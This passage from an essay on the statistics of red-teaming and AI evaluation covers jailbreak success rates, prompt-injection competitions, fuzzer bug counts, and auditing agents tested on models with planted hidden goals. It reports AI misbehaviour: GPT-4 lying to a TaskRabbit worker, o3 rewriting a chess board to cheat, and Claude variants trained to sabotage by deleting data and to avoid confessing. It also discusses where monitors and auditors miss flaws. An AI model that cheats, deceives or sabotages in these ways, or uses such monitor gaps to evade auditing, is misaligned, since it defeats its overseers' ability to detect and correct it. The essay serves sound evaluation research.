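| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 9.6 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63% | 6.7 |
| 392 | 32% | 98% | 3.0 |
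| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | 1.6 |
| 5,000 | 99% | Nearly 100% | 1.01 |

After 5,000 attempts, a find is almost no evidence of skill, because either red-teamer would nearly always have one. The full count is much more informative. If 1,000 attempts produced exactly one find, the odds shift by a factor of about 840 toward the weaker red-teamer, since the better one would average about ten. With the counts for a whole group, a tester can also apply the beta-binomial shrinkage described earlier.

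### When can we compare success rates?

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a published attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. They argue that two such rates are comparable if two conditions hold. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying probabilities are of the same kind, so that comparing them makes sense. The second, measurement validity, is that the rates measure those probabilities accurately.

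Their main example of incoherence is a well-cited study by Huang and colleagues, which reported success rates of 89% for its new jailbreaking method and 31% for an established one on the same model. For the new method, the researchers collected 392 answers to each harmful request (eight under each of 49 settings), and a scoring program picked the most promising. For the established method, they collected one answer per request. As with the two equally skilled red-teamers above, the number of tries alone could explain the gap. The new method may still be better, but a fair test would give both methods the same number of tries.

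Chouldechova and colleagues then ran a similar experiment with 100 requests, collecting 49 answers to each under every setting. The single-try success rate stayed near 20% under almost every setting. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries varied much more, because it depends on both the average chance of success and how that chance varies across requests. If 20 requests always succeed and 80 never do, the single-try rate is 20%, and the share that succeed at least once in 49 tries is also 20%. If every request instead has a 20% chance on each try, the single-try rate is the same, but practically every request succeeds at least once.

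Repeating a request many times is therefore a strong baseline, and a red-teamer with a sophisticated method should have to beat it. Another study had compared 17 jailbreaking methods, each allowed about 50 tries per request, with a baseline of one plain try. On one of the safest models in that study, the baseline scored 0.31 and the best method scored 0.88, but most of the 17 methods scored below 0.6. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the plain requests 50 times on that model, with a setting chosen to suit repetition, they reached 0.83. The two studies used different graders, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 isn't exact, but repetition removed most of the best method's apparent advantage over a plain request.

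### Mistakes by the grader

Even a coherent comparison fails if the grader is wrong more often about one system than another. Write a for the true success rate, TPR (true positive rate) for the grader's sensitivity, and FPR (false positive rate) for its false-alarm rate. The expected published rate is

TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the grader is right 80% of the time on each. But the published rates average 46% for one system and 60% for the other. This happens if the grader has a sensitivity of 76% and a false-alarm rate of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. A grader that is equally accurate on both systems can still skew the comparison, because its mix of errors can differ between them.

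Someone who knows the two error rates for each system can reverse the formula:

a = (published rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 50% for both systems. The error rates have to come from cases where the right verdict is known, such as a sample that experts have checked or a test with planted flaws.

Changing the grader can reverse a ranking of models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study that graded the same attack in two ways. A rule-based grader counted successes in 24% of cases for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a grader based on ChatGPT counted 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. These figures don't show which model is easier to attack.

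More attempts produce more false finds. If a grader wrongly accepts 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, then 392 attempts per request will produce at least one false find for 98% of requests, even against a perfectly safe system. The red-teamer who makes the most attempts may therefore collect the most false finds, unless somebody checks them.

### Easy targets

A red-teamer's success rate also depends on what they choose to attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which people attacked 13 models through the documents, web pages and other outside material that AI agents read. Attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. At those rates, a typical participant making 100 attempts is almost certain to succeed at least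 once against Gemini but has only a 39% chance of doing so against Claude.

The organisers hid the models' names, so participants couldn't pick a model known to be weak, but red-teamers outside a competition can. A find against a hard target is also better evidence that the attack is strong. The attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against the other models. Practically none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

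A red-teamer can sometimes score highly without finding a flaw, because the requests used in the test may not be harmful. The 160 "harmful" requests in the study of 17 jailbreaking methods included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests about political activities, a category with one of the highest reported success rates, with the policy they were supposed to violate. Complying would clearly violate the policy in one case and clearly not in two, and the other seven were borderline.

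### Missing failures

Dziemian and colleagues recorded 271,588 attempts, of which participants submitted 67,634 for judging after seeing the model's response. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions, so someone who saw only the submissions would overestimate the success rate per attempt fourfold. Readers could not calculate a success rate from the published successes alone.

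In a similar competition in 2025, the success rate depended heavily on the unit of counting. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts and over 62,000 successes, or about 3.4% of attempts. It gives the overall success rate as 12.7% because it divides by user sessions, and one session can contain many attempts. Both figures are legitimate, but comparing one red-teamer's rate per session with another's rate per attempt would be a serious mistake.

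A reader also needs to know how many other people tried and failed. If a thousand people make ten attempts each, with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, about ten of them will find something. Those ten can all truthfully say that they succeeded within ten tries, which looks like a success rate of at least 10%.

The number of people who tried also matters when nobody finds anything. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a defence it had built, and that not all of them became active. A clean result would therefore be weaker evidence of safety than if all 405 had tried.

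### Severity ratings made afterwards

A red-teamer who decides what counts as serious only after seeing the results has more chances of success than the number of attempts suggests. Suppose there are ten kinds of alarming behaviour, and each turns up independently in 1% of attempts. A red-teamer who named one kind in advance has a 1% chance of success per attempt, while one who accepts any of the ten has a 9.6% chance and can then present whatever turned up as the original goal.

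Picking the most severe find also produces a winner's curse. If a red-teamer has 20 equally serious finds, and ratings on a ten-point scale have random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest rating will be about 1.9 points too high on average. A second rater can correct this by scoring that find without knowing its first score.

Dziemian and colleagues avoided the first problem by writing the criteria for each scenario beforehand. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the model had taken the specified harmful action, and a language model rated the response from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria. An attack passed only if every rating was above 7, a threshold the organisers based on earlier competitions and didn't tune on the new results. The language model could still rate a response incorrectly, but nobody could relax the standard for a favourite find.

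### Who makes the finds?

The 2026 competition attracted 464 participants, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that a few skilled ones had a disproportionate influence. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the finds, but the top 50 also accounted for about 88% of the attempts. If the same 50 people led both lists, their success rate per attempt was about the same as everyone else's.

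| | Top 50 | Other 414 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per person | 4,780 | 79 |
| Finds per person | 152 | 2.5 |
| Finds per 100 attempts | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The average member of the top 50 had about 60 times as many finds, but their success rate was no higher. Persistence is valuable to an employer who wants many flaws found, but the totals are not evidence that the top 50 were more likely to succeed on each attempt.

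They also don't prove equal skill. The most active participants may have attacked harder targets, which would lower their success rate, and individuals within each group may have differed widely. At a success rate of 3.2%, the standard error from chance alone is about 2 percentage points for someone with 79 attempts, so an occasional participant's rate is almost useless for ranking. With 4,780 attempts, the standard error is about a quarter of a point, if the attempts are independent.

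A red-teamer's successes often aren't independent, because someone who discovers an approach that works can reuse it. Across the whole competition, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, but for several models they rose faster for a while, possibly because participants found effective approaches and reapplied them. In a sample of successful attacks, Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 near-copies, all from one person, that covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. A tester should report both the number of successes and the number of distinct ideas, because counting 63 discoveries exaggerates how often that person had a new idea, while counting only one ignores how widely the idea worked.

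The reruns help to separate good attacks from lucky ones. Each attack in the competition was tried once against a model. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same model, many failed, but at least half worked again. If success had been pure luck, the repeats would have worked only as often as any other attempt, which was between 0.5% and 1.3% for the three Claude models. The difference implies a score reliability of roughly 0.5 for a single try, so about half the variation in results came from lasting differences between attacks and the rest from luck.

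This is evidence about attacks, though, and an employer wants to know whether the red-teamers would succeed again with new attacks. Totals from one competition can't show that. The organisers of a competition with several waves could measure it by correlating people's success rates in one wave, adjusted for target difficulty, with their rates in the next. The correlation would estimate r for red-teamers, as the correlation between seasons does for forecasters.

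#### What the scoring rewards

The 2025 competition had almost 2,000 participants, who averaged over 900 attempts and about 31 successes. Its $171,800 prize pool rewarded total successes, speed and being the first to break a model, among other things. A leaderboard based on totals partly measures how much time people had. Being first depends on timing as well as ability, since a participant who starts an hour late may find the same flaw and get no credit.

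Some contests can't separate their best participants because too many people finish. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest with 504 registrants, of whom 217 were active. About 98% of the active players solved the introductory task, and about 34%, or roughly 70 people, solved the final and hardest one. An employer can't tell from that result which of those 70 is best.

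Finer scoring can better distinguish between red-teamers. In a European Space Agency contest, entrants had to reconstruct hidden triggers that the organisers had planted in forecasting models, and the score measured how close they came. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) reports that the differences in rank were statistically significant among the top five teams, but not between 6th and 12th place. Only 230 of the 1,396 entrants submitted a solution, so fifth place is less exceptional than it would be if all of them had.

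Experience may be a poor substitute for a test of a red-teamer's skill. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that eight of the ten highest individual scorers in one security contest had attended two or fewer such contests before, including four who had attended none. To tell whether experience helped, we would need to know how many of the other participants were newcomers. People who rated their own expertise highly generally scored better, unlike the forecasters discussed earlier, whose self-rated expertise did not correlate with accuracy.

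### Bug counts in software testing

Researchers who build automated bug finders have faced the same problem for longer. One such tool, a fuzzer, feeds a program huge numbers of partly random inputs to find crashes and other faults. Developers often advertise how many CVEs (entries in a public catalogue of security vulnerabilities) their fuzzer has led to.

Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 150 randomly chosen papers on fuzzing from leading conferences between 2018 and 2023. (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a common label for reviews in computer security.) Of these papers, 59 claimed CVEs, and Schloegel and colleagues traced what had happened to the 339 CVEs listed in a random 35 of those 59.

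| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Valid, and fixed or at least acknowledged | 43% |
| Details still withheld | 26% |
| Ignored by the software's maintainers | 20% |
| Invalid, such as duplicates or reports of things that weren't bugs | 11% |

Even if every withheld CVE was valid, almost a third of the total had been rejected or ignored. An ignored report can still describe a real bug, but in 14 cases the developers had abandoned the software years earlier or hardly anyone used it. Easy targets like these inflate a red-teamer's count. However, 18 of the 35 papers claimed only CVEs that had been fixed.

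Schloegel and colleagues also tried to reproduce the results of eight papers. The failures illustrate how a count can mislead, though not how common such problems are, because they chose papers in which something had attracted attention. One fuzzer, MemLock, produced many more "unique crashes" than the older tool AFL. Schloegel and colleagues traced the crashes on three programs to their causes and found that AFL had detected four bugs and MemLock three. Six of MemLock's 26 listed CVEs were for a single bug. Another paper claimed seven vulnerabilities in modern browser engines, but the developers had rejected all of them.

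The award-winning fuzzer DARWIN adjusted its choices with a method modelled on evolution. Schloegel and colleagues replaced that method with random choices and found no statistically significant difference. DARWIN still ranked above the older tools overall, so parts of it may have been useful, but the test gave no evidence that the evolutionary method helped. Repeating a plain request 50 times is a similar test of whether a sophisticated jailbreak adds anything.

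Few of the 150 papers could rule out luck. In 63% of them, the researchers ran no statistical test, and some of the others used too few runs for their test to reach significance. Suppose two fuzzers run three times each, and every run of one beats every run of the other. There are 20 ways to divide six ranked runs into two groups of three, and in two of them one group takes the top three places, so equally good fuzzers would produce a result this one-sided 10% of the time. The most popular test uses only the order of the results, so it can never reach the usual 5% threshold with three runs each.

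A fuzzer with more computing time can make more attempts. Schloegel and colleagues found that about three quarters of the papers they reviewed gave the competing tools equal computing resources. About 5% clearly didn't, and another 15% were unclear.

Contest organisers can discourage bad reports by penalising them. In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems competed to find and repair software vulnerabilities, and each team's points were multiplied by a factor based on the accuracy of its submissions. But a score that accounts for false alarms can still combine several abilities. The winner scored 392.8 points, almost 80% more than the runner-up's 219.4. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of the contest, most of the gap came from differences in stability, because several systems stopped working properly during the six-day competition. Stability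 is useful in an automated evaluator, but an employer shouldn't conclude from these scores that the winner was 80% better at finding bugs.

### Anecdotes about scheming

Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red-teaming from their conditions when it aims only to prove that a behaviour is possible or to uncover problems nobody had thought of. Such examples become misleading when people use them as evidence of how a system usually behaves.

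In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025) criticise research on AI scheming, which means the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people didn't intend. They argue that much of the best-known evidence consists of striking examples, often without a comparison group or an estimate of how often the behaviour would occur by chance. They don't deny that AI systems may scheme.

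They compare this with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, which looked like the invention of a new phrase. Researchers noted such feats but didn't work out how many apt combinations random signing would produce. If one random pair in a thousand looked meaningful, an animal that made a thousand pairs would have a 63% chance of producing at least one that did.

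The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs, so part of Nim's apparent ability came from the people evaluating him.

Summerfield and colleagues see a similar problem in a well-known story in which GPT-4 hired a TaskRabbit worker and lied to them to get past a test meant to block bots. A researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model, and the full transcript isn't public. This help doesn't make the exercise worthless, since pushing a system hard is a red-teamer's job. But the more the evaluator contributes, the less we can infer about what the model would do by itself.

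They recommend that researchers who present examples also report how often the behaviour occurred and in what circumstances. In one study they discuss, models playing chess against a strong program sometimes tried to cheat by altering the game. OpenAI's o3 attempted to rewrite the board in 74% of games and DeepSeek R1 in 8%, but a single transcript from each could have looked equally alarming.

#### Replies to the critique

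Summerfield and colleagues agree that anecdotes can reveal a possible danger, but argue that we can't judge the size of the risk without knowing whether the behaviour repeats. This responds to the objection that anecdotes are enough for someone who worries about the worst case. In their example, a tennis player who wrongly calls an opponent's serve out may be cheating or may have made an honest mistake, and only a pattern of bad calls can show which.

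This answer is right about how often a behaviour occurs, but other claims need less evidence. If a developer says that a model always follows a rule, one confirmed violation disproves the claim without a control group. A single demonstration can also show that a model has an ability, if the behaviour is too complex to arise by accident.

Another reply is that scheming could be catastrophic, so researchers should accept weaker evidence and act before it is too late. Summerfield and colleagues object that letting the stakes influence the assessment of the evidence invites groupthink. A company can keep the two separate. If it estimates only a 5% chance that a warning is correct, it can still delay a release because the possible harm is so great, without raising that estimate or its opinion of the person who gave the warning.

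Summerfield and colleagues accept that AI models change so quickly that a study could be obsolete before it includes every possible control, and that publishing early is sometimes justified. But they think researchers had put too much weight on speed. Counting attempts is an easy way to restore some of the balance between speed and rigor, because a program can log them automatically while the red-teamer works.

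*Scheming in the wild* (2026) later took up this criticism. It acknowledges that anecdotal evidence has drawn attention to the risk, but calls for experiments that test hypotheses and for more evidence of what models tend to do rather than what they can do. It also uses publicly available information to look for incidents outside the laboratory. These avoid the objection that a researcher contrived the scenario. But people mostly report conversations that surprised them, so estimating how common the behaviour is still requires knowing how many ordinary conversations took place.

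## Testing automated evaluators on cases with known answers

If we know the attempt budget, we know how much work went into a find, but not how many flaws the evaluator missed. That gap is serious for automated evaluators because most of their results are clean reports. People notice a dramatic catch, but they can't tell from a clean report alone whether the evaluator missed a flaw.

Testers can count the flaws an evaluator misses if they plant the flaws themselves. They mix flawed cases with similar cases that have no flaw (clean controls) and don't tell the evaluator which are which. The flawed cases measure sensitivity (the share of flaws the evaluator finds), and the clean controls measure the false-alarm rate (the share of sound cases it reports as flawed).

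### What a clean report is worth

Suppose a company uses an evaluator with a 5% false-alarm rate to check 1,000 AI systems, 10 of which have a serious flaw. The table compares two possible sensitivities.

| | Sensitivity 60% | Sensitivity 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed systems reported | 6 | 1 |
| Sound systems reported | About 50 | About 50 |
| Share of reports that are right | 11% | 2% |
| Flawed systems missed | 4 | 9 |
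| Chance of a flaw after a clean report | 0.42% | 0.95% |

Even with the higher sensitivity, only about 6 of 55 reports are right, because there are 99 sound systems for every flawed one. The reports are still useful, since people can find six of the ten flaws by examining 55 systems instead of 1,000.

Before the check, each system has a 1% chance of being flawed. A clean report lowers this to about 0.4% if sensitivity is 60%, but only to about 0.95% if it is 10%. In general, if the chance of a flaw beforehand is p, sensitivity is s and the false-alarm rate is f,

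chance of a flaw after a clean report = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

When s equals f, this works out at p, so a clean report is worthless no matter how many flaws the evaluator has caught.

A single famous catch does little to distinguish a sensitive evaluator from an insensitive one. An evaluator with 60% sensitivity is almost certain to catch at least one of the ten flaws, but one with 10% sensitivity still has a 65% chance. Learning that an evaluator caught at least one therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the higher sensitivity by only about 1.5.

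### How many planted flaws a test needs

If an evaluator misses a share m of flaws, its chance of missing none of n planted flaws is (1 − m)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that a perfect score can't rule out at 95% confidence:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Planted flaws, none missed | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

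An evaluator that finds all ten planted flaws may still miss a quarter of all flaws. For larger tests in which the evaluator finds all n planted flaws, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three.

The same formula applies to clean controls. If an evaluator raises no false alarms on 100 of them, its false-alarm rate could still be 3%. Among the 1,000 systems above, that rate would produce about 30 false reports and at most ten true ones. A test for rare flaws therefore needs hundreds of clean controls.

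The formula also assumes that the planted flaws are unrelated, so ten variations on one flaw don't count as ten.

### Agents that audit other models

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes three AI agents that look for hidden problems in language models. Researchers tested the agents on models they had trained to misbehave.

The first agent investigates a model that has a secret goal, using conversation, searches of the training data and tools for examining the model's internals. It identified the goal in 13% of single runs, and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Four independent runs would have about a 43% chance of at least one success, so pooling many runs did roughly as well as four runs would if someone could always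 recognise the right answer among them.

Both rates come from one model with one secret goal, so they don't measure what share of other secret goals the agent would find. Anthropic had also developed the agent on this same puzzle, so it wasn't a held-out test.

The second agent builds tests for a behaviour that a researcher names. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. The failures were concentrated in a few subtle or rare behaviours, so the 88% figure overstates the agent's reliability for someone mainly worried about those. The third agent, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model, found seven of ten planted behaviours. With only ten cases, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 35% to 93%. A person also has to review the many suspicious transcripts it produces.

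#### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in models, such as flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They used two methods to train in each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, and made a separate model for each combination, 56 in all. An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

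With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool used a second language model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue, and it raised the success rate to 58.0%. Other tools made the agent worse. One was meant to make the target model more honest, but it often led the model to report problems it didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%.

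The way a flaw was trained into a model affected the agent's success rate about as much as the choice of tools did. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. The researchers had trained the easiest group on documents describing the behaviour. They had trained the hardest on conversations demonstrating it, and had used a stronger method to discourage that group from confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind of training best approximates the difficulty of auditing future models. So an evaluator's sensitivity can't be given as a single figure that applies to all models.

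These success rates also don't measure false alarms. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so there were no controls without one, and wrong guesses were not penalised. An agent that always makes ten guesses never reports that a model has no problem. Before a company used it to clear models for release, someone would have to test it with the option of reporting that nothing is wrong.

#### Three saboteurs and two clean models

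Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and included two benign versions as controls. An automated agent tested all five and wrote reports. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs.

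He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for both benign models. But catching three out of three saboteurs is compatible with a miss rate of up to 63%, and clearing two out of two benign models is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 78%. The saboteurs were also easier to catch than careful ones would be, because nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing.

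The agent's own summary and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. It had nearly always flagged sabotage in individual transcripts, but this evidence got lost when it combined thousands of them. The benign models also misbehaved fairly often, so their averages were hard to distinguish from the saboteurs'. Treutlein and colleagues say the agent would have caught all three without help if they had compared the saboteurs with the ordinary public version of Sonnet 4.5, which behaves better. Because easy controls can inflate an evaluator's score in this way, testers should choose controls that resemble the benign systems the agent will evaluate in practice.

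### Language models as judges

Judges that grade a single piece of work are easier to test on many cases. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested six language models as judges of AI agents' work in a simulated medical records system. The test used 193 correct pieces of work and 416 copies with one error each, such as an order for the wrong patient or a dose ten times too high. Each judge assessed the originals and the copies separately.

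When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct work. Many of the planted errors didn't change the final answer, and the judges flagged copies with those errors about as often as the originals. Someone who collected only the correct catches would have had hundreds, even though the verdicts carried no information about these errors.

The judges did much better when they could see everything the agent had done and the records it had retrieved. The table shows four of these judges. Its last two columns apply their error rates to a case where one piece of work in 100 contains an error.

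| Judge | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Share of warnings that are right | Chance of an error after a clean verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 96% | 14% | 6% | 0.05% |
| Qwen3 32B | 89% | 5% | 15% | 0.12% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 3% | 22% | 0.16% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 71% | 1% | 42% | 0.30% |

(The last two columns are rough because they use rounded error rates. Ghafouri gives 25% as the share of right warnings for the strongest judge, rising to 63% if one piece of work in 20 contains an error.)

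One judge catches the most errors and its clean verdicts are the most reassuring, but about 94% of its warnings are false. Which judge is best depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with the time people spend checking warnings.

#### Error rates by type of flaw

An evaluator's overall sensitivity can hide a type of error that it almost never catches. Ghafouri compared the six judges with two automatic checks: the benchmark's own grader, which had the reference answers, and a separate program that checked each step against fixed rules.

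| Planted error | Benchmark's grader | Rule-based checker | Average judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Wrong unit | 100% | 30% | 99% |
| Wrong medical code | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Required lab test skipped | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 100% | 70% | 49% |
| All errors | 91% | 71% | 84% |

The grader with the highest overall sensitivity missed all 38 cases in which the agent had skipped a required lab test, so a clean report from it is no evidence that the agent did the test. MedGemma, a judge with extra medical training, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught all nine.

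Different kinds of evaluator can catch errors that the others miss. A majority vote of the six judges caught 87% of the errors, and adding the rule-based checker raised this to 97%. Adding more judges of the same kind helped much less, because they tended to miss the same errors. For the same reason, six clean verdicts from similar judges are much weaker evidence than six independent ones would be. The checker's false-alarm rate is unknown, because every clean control Ghafouri used had already passed the checker.

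#### Judges that reject too much or too little

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested twelve language models on 114 pairs of hardware designs, one correct and one with a bug, showing them one design at a time. Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but the share of correct designs wrongly rejected ranged from 2% to 59% across all twelve. GPT-4.1 would have looked excellent if judged only by the bugs it caught, since it missed just 1.8% of them, but it also rejected 58.8% of the correct designs.

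Some catches were also right for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy designs but identified the actual defect in only 41%. If a tester counts every flag on a flawed case as a hit, an evaluator that flags everything will get a perfect sensitivity score.

Other judges accept bad answers more often than they reject good ones. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that accepting a wrong answer accounted for 60% to 65% of the errors its three best small judges made on mathematics and reasoning questions. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests how well language models judge compliance with human rights, found that three of its judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers.

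The same judge can miss more violations of one kind and raise more false alarms on another, so a tester can't assume that error rates measured on one kind hold for the other. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a judge looking for breaches of confidentiality missed one of 62 and wrongly flagged 95 of 793 sound cases. When it looked for unauthorised actions, it missed nine of 64 and wrongly flagged 26 of 791 sound cases.

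#### When the warning never reaches anyone

A judge may notice a flaw without the company hearing about it. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders and the automated checks meant to catch its mistakes. In 100 test conversations, people confirmed 23 distinct defects, while the check that could block a release reported no failures. By the rule of three, that check probably catches fewer than 13% of such defects.

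The judge inside the system could detect these problems, and in a later set of 220 conversations it noted a suspected bug in 125. But it could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed nearly all its notes about order confirmations and shopping carts under brand voice. The check that blocked releases didn't use those scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. Testing the judge alone would not have revealed that its scores had no effect on releases, so testers should follow each planted flaw through to the final decision.

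### A hundred runs on one kernel flaw

In 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown vulnerability in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) also reports the failures, which is unusual for such a striking success.

Heelan had first tested whether o3 could find a different vulnerability, which he had already found by hand. He gave the model about 3,300 lines of relevant code and ran the same request 100 times. It found the flaw in 8 runs, concluded there was no bug in 66 and gave a false positive in 28. (These figures add up to 102, and Heelan doesn't explain the difference.) Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never did.

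If the runs are independent and each has an 8% chance of finding the flaw, a user would need 36 runs for a 95% chance of finding it at least once. Those runs would also produce about ten false reports. A user who did only one run would most likely have received a clean report on code with a serious vulnerability.

Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, and it found the known flaw in only 1 of 100 runs. While reading the other outputs, he came across a report of the new vulnerability. He put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50. Headlines saying that o3 had found a kernel vulnerability were accurate, but they made it sound much more dependable than its 99 misses of the known flaw in the same experiment suggest.

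The experiment is a limited measure of reliability because it tested only one known flaw, which may be easier or harder to find than most. Every run also used code that contained a real flaw, so the 28 false reports don't measure the false-alarm rate on sound code.

#### Vulnerability discovery in 2026

AI systems have since become far better at this. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals from its search for vulnerabilities in open-source software, which uses Claude Mythos Preview and other models. By 2 November 2026, the models had produced 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%.

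About 6% of the reviewed reports were wrong. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound pieces of code that the models wrongly reported, and we can't calculate it without knowing how many sound pieces they examined. If they examined a million and wrongly reported 400, the rate would be 0.04%. The share of wrong reports matters more to people reading the reports, but it would rise if the same models searched software with fewer bugs left to find.

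The definition of a valid report is also generous. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts duplicates and real bugs that the software's maintainers won't fix as confirmed findings. An earlier update, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), shows that a stricter definition lowers the share of valid findings. Of 1,752 reviewed findings that the model had rated high or critical in severity, 90.6% were real, but reviewers agreed with that rating for only 62.4%.

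None of these figures shows how many vulnerabilities the models missed, but a later search can give some idea. In *Myths in R2Land*, the developer known as pancake (2026) describes receiving 372 reports from Anthropic's scanner about radare2, a program for analysing software. He tested all of them and spotted no false positives. Earlier that year he had fixed all the bugs from a search with OpenAI's Daybreak, so that search apparently missed many others, unless most of the 372 bugs were introduced after it.

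### Are planted flaws too easy?

The main objection to these tests is that planted flaws may differ from natural ones. For example, swapping a plus sign for a minus sign creates a bug, but perhaps not one that programmers typically make. Anthropic acknowledges that the behaviours it planted may be unrepresentative. Sheshadri and colleagues note that their kind of narrow training leaves traces in a model, which may make its flaws easier to find than flaws that develop gradually.

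Mahmud tested the objection on 42 of the hardware designs. Each had one natural bug, which a language model had made while trying to write correct code, and one planted bug, which a program had made by changing one operation. In 504 reviews of each kind, the twelve reviewing models missed the natural bug 28 times (5.6%) and the planted bug 9 times (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that a planted bug often changes a single visible symbol, whereas code with a natural bug looks right throughout. Because the reviews cover only 42 designs, a few especially difficult bugs could account for much of the difference, but ten of the twelve models missed more natural bugs than planted ones.

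The difference of four percentage points matters because the risk that remains after a clean report is almost proportional to the miss rate. If one design in 100 is flawed, that risk is about three times as high with the miss rate for natural flaws as with the rate for planted ones.

More careful planting can make the flaws look natural. *WitnessGym* (2026) compared 700 planted software bugs with 700 from real projects. Two language models judged which looked more realistic without knowing each bug's source, and the study concluded that the planted bugs resembled the real ones. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) ran a similar check with experienced programmers and found no evidence that they could reliably tell the difference. These results answer the complaint that planted bugs are obvious fakes, but they don't establish that planted bugs are as hard to find as real ones, because two bugs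 can look equally natural even when one is much harder to notice.

Planted flaws can also be harder to detect than natural ones. The most difficult models in AuditBench had been trained not to confess, and an ordinary flawed model might never receive such training. The best protection is to vary the flaws and how they get into the system, then report the results for each kind, so that a company can see whether sensitivity stays high for all of them or drops sharply for some.

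It also helps if the people who plant the flaws don't know how the evaluator works, since they may otherwise choose flaws that suit it, and if the evaluator's developers don't see the flaws before the test. Sheshadri and colleagues partly did this by developing their tools on 12 of the 56 models, which covered only six of the 14 behaviours.

Testers can add natural flaws that somebody confirmed later, as Heelan did with the kernel vulnerability he had found by hand. They run the evaluator on the system as it was before the fix and see whether it finds the flaw. But these flaws are known only because someone found them, so the ones that are hardest to find are underrepresented, and a language model's training data may have included a description of a published flaw. The answer key can be wrong too. Mahmud removed six supposedly buggy designs after discovering that they worked and had failed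 only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six accounted for half of all the apparent misses.

Comparing two evaluators' findings can also help estimate how many natural flaws both have missed. Suppose one finds 30 flaws in a program and another, working independently, finds 20, with 12 flaws on both lists. The first found 12 of the second's 20, which suggests that its sensitivity is about 60% and that its 30 finds come from a total of about 50 flaws. Together they found 38, so about 12 remain. If some flaws are easy for both evaluators and others are hard for both, the true number remaining is higher.

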